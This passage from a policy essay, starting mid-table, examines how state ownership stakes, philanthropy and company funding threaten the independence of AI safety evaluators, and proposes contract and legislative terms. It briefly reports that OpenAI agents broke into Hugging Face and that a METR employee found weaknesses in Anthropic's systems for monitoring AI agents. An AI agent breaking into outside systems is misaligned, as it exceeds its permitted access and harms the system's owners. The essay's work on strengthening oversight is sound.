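| Kalkar and colleagues | Partly, because a company can challenge an evaluator over a documented conflict, though a part-owned company has little reason to |
| ISO/IEC 17020, type A | Yes, unless the state has no ability to influence the result |

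New laws mostly don't address the problem either. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. An auditor that took no money from developers would presumably qualify even if its government owned half of a developer. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would have the Commerce Department license the evaluators, and the department already makes investment deals with companies. Europe's rules are still undecided. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts how independent outside evaluators should be. A rule about evaluators and developers that share an owner would be appropriate there.

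### Other payers have interests too

Philanthropy can move faster than governments. In July 2026 Resolution, a new non-profit, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes it as the funder's largest AI safety grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the decision took six weeks from the first conversation. $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Tying that money to growth rather than findings is good for the research's independence.

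But Resolution's only initial funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Resolution also expects a great deal of new philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock-market listing. The grant would fund a £60 million evaluator for only about two years. Because Resolution mainly does research rather than testing other people's models, the grant is little evidence of how a donor would react to an adverse finding.

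Company money can support good work too. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced OpenAI's $7.5 million commitment to the Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant programme. That is about a fifth of the £27 million total reported in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants pay for research that may help every developer, so OpenAI has little reason to interfere with most of it. It would have more reason if the programme paid for tests of OpenAI's models.

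Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. Brundage's institute, AVERI, is partly funded by an AI insurance company, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Nothing suggests that this shaped their paper. The argument is sound for harms that insurers cover, but an insurer has much less reason to pay for tests of a catastrophe that its policies exclude.

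Involving many governments does not remove private ties either. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

Funders that want different findings can limit each other's influence over an evaluator. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. One committee oversees its research and another reviews it. A study biased toward one sponsor would anger the other. A state fund that owns part of a developer can't create this balance by funding an evaluator jointly with that developer, because both lose from bad news. It would do better to share the funding with a health ministry or an insurer, which would have to pay for harm caused by the developer's systems.

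### What separation costs

A separate evaluator lacks some of the advantages of a national institute. Its staff may not see intelligence about how criminals or foreign armies use AI. Ministers may also take longer to hear its warnings, and even longer to trust them, while an official in the same building can brief a minister within minutes when a model turns out to be dangerous.

An evaluator outside government may also get less access to models. Adan and colleagues point out that developers decide who gets to examine their models and how closely. Developers may find a government harder to refuse. The Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that draft European rules would give the European Commission's evaluations access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and everything the developer's own employees can see. But the EU's AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent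 experts to carry out these evaluations, so a law can give strong access to people outside government.

Private evaluators have also gained access to companies, with mixed results. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. But when METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, they had six days on site and could not query the model involved. A legal right of access would have helped them more than being employed by a government.

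The loss of democratic control is harder to reduce. With a ten-year endowment, voters can't redirect the money if they come to care more about fraud than bioweapons, and a group of experts with similar views could spend it on the risks they care about most. A public review every five years, scrutiny by the national auditor and parliament's power to change the mandate by law would give voters some control without letting a minister punish the evaluator for a single report.

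A government could keep a small classified team for urgent and secret work and leave public reports to the separate evaluator. Officials might gradually give the classified team all the important models, so the government should publish how many models each body tested each year.

### Minimum terms and stronger terms

A fund and a ministry could agree the following minimum terms by contract within a few months, without a new law, provided the evaluator is a separate legal person:

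1. The evaluator gets at least three years' money in advance, and the funder can end the agreement only for a stated breach that an outside arbitrator confirms.
2. It chooses its models and tests within subjects that the government has published, and records its plan before testing.
3. It may publish without consent. Developers and security officials can ask for redactions on listed grounds by a fixed date, and the report says whether the cuts affect its conclusions.
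4. The fund sees no unpublished results, and none of its staff or directors sit on the evaluator's board.
5. The state lists its percentage stake in every developer, through every vehicle, and the evaluator prints the relevant stakes in each report.

The stronger terms keep all of these and need legislation:

1. A law creates the evaluator, guarantees its right to publish and gives it access to models.
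2. It receives an endowment large enough for ten years, with no shares in developers.
3. An independent board appoints its head for a single term and can remove the head only for published reasons.
4. It tests every model above a set threshold, and an evaluator without ties to the state repeats the main tests wherever the state's stake is large.
5. No minister below the head of government oversees both the shares and the evaluator.
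6. Staff can report interference to the national auditor, and the evaluator can take urgent dangers straight to the legislature.

A government that can't meet even the minimum requirements should start with the list of stakes. The list costs almost nothing to produce and helps readers decide how much to trust everything else the evaluator publishes.
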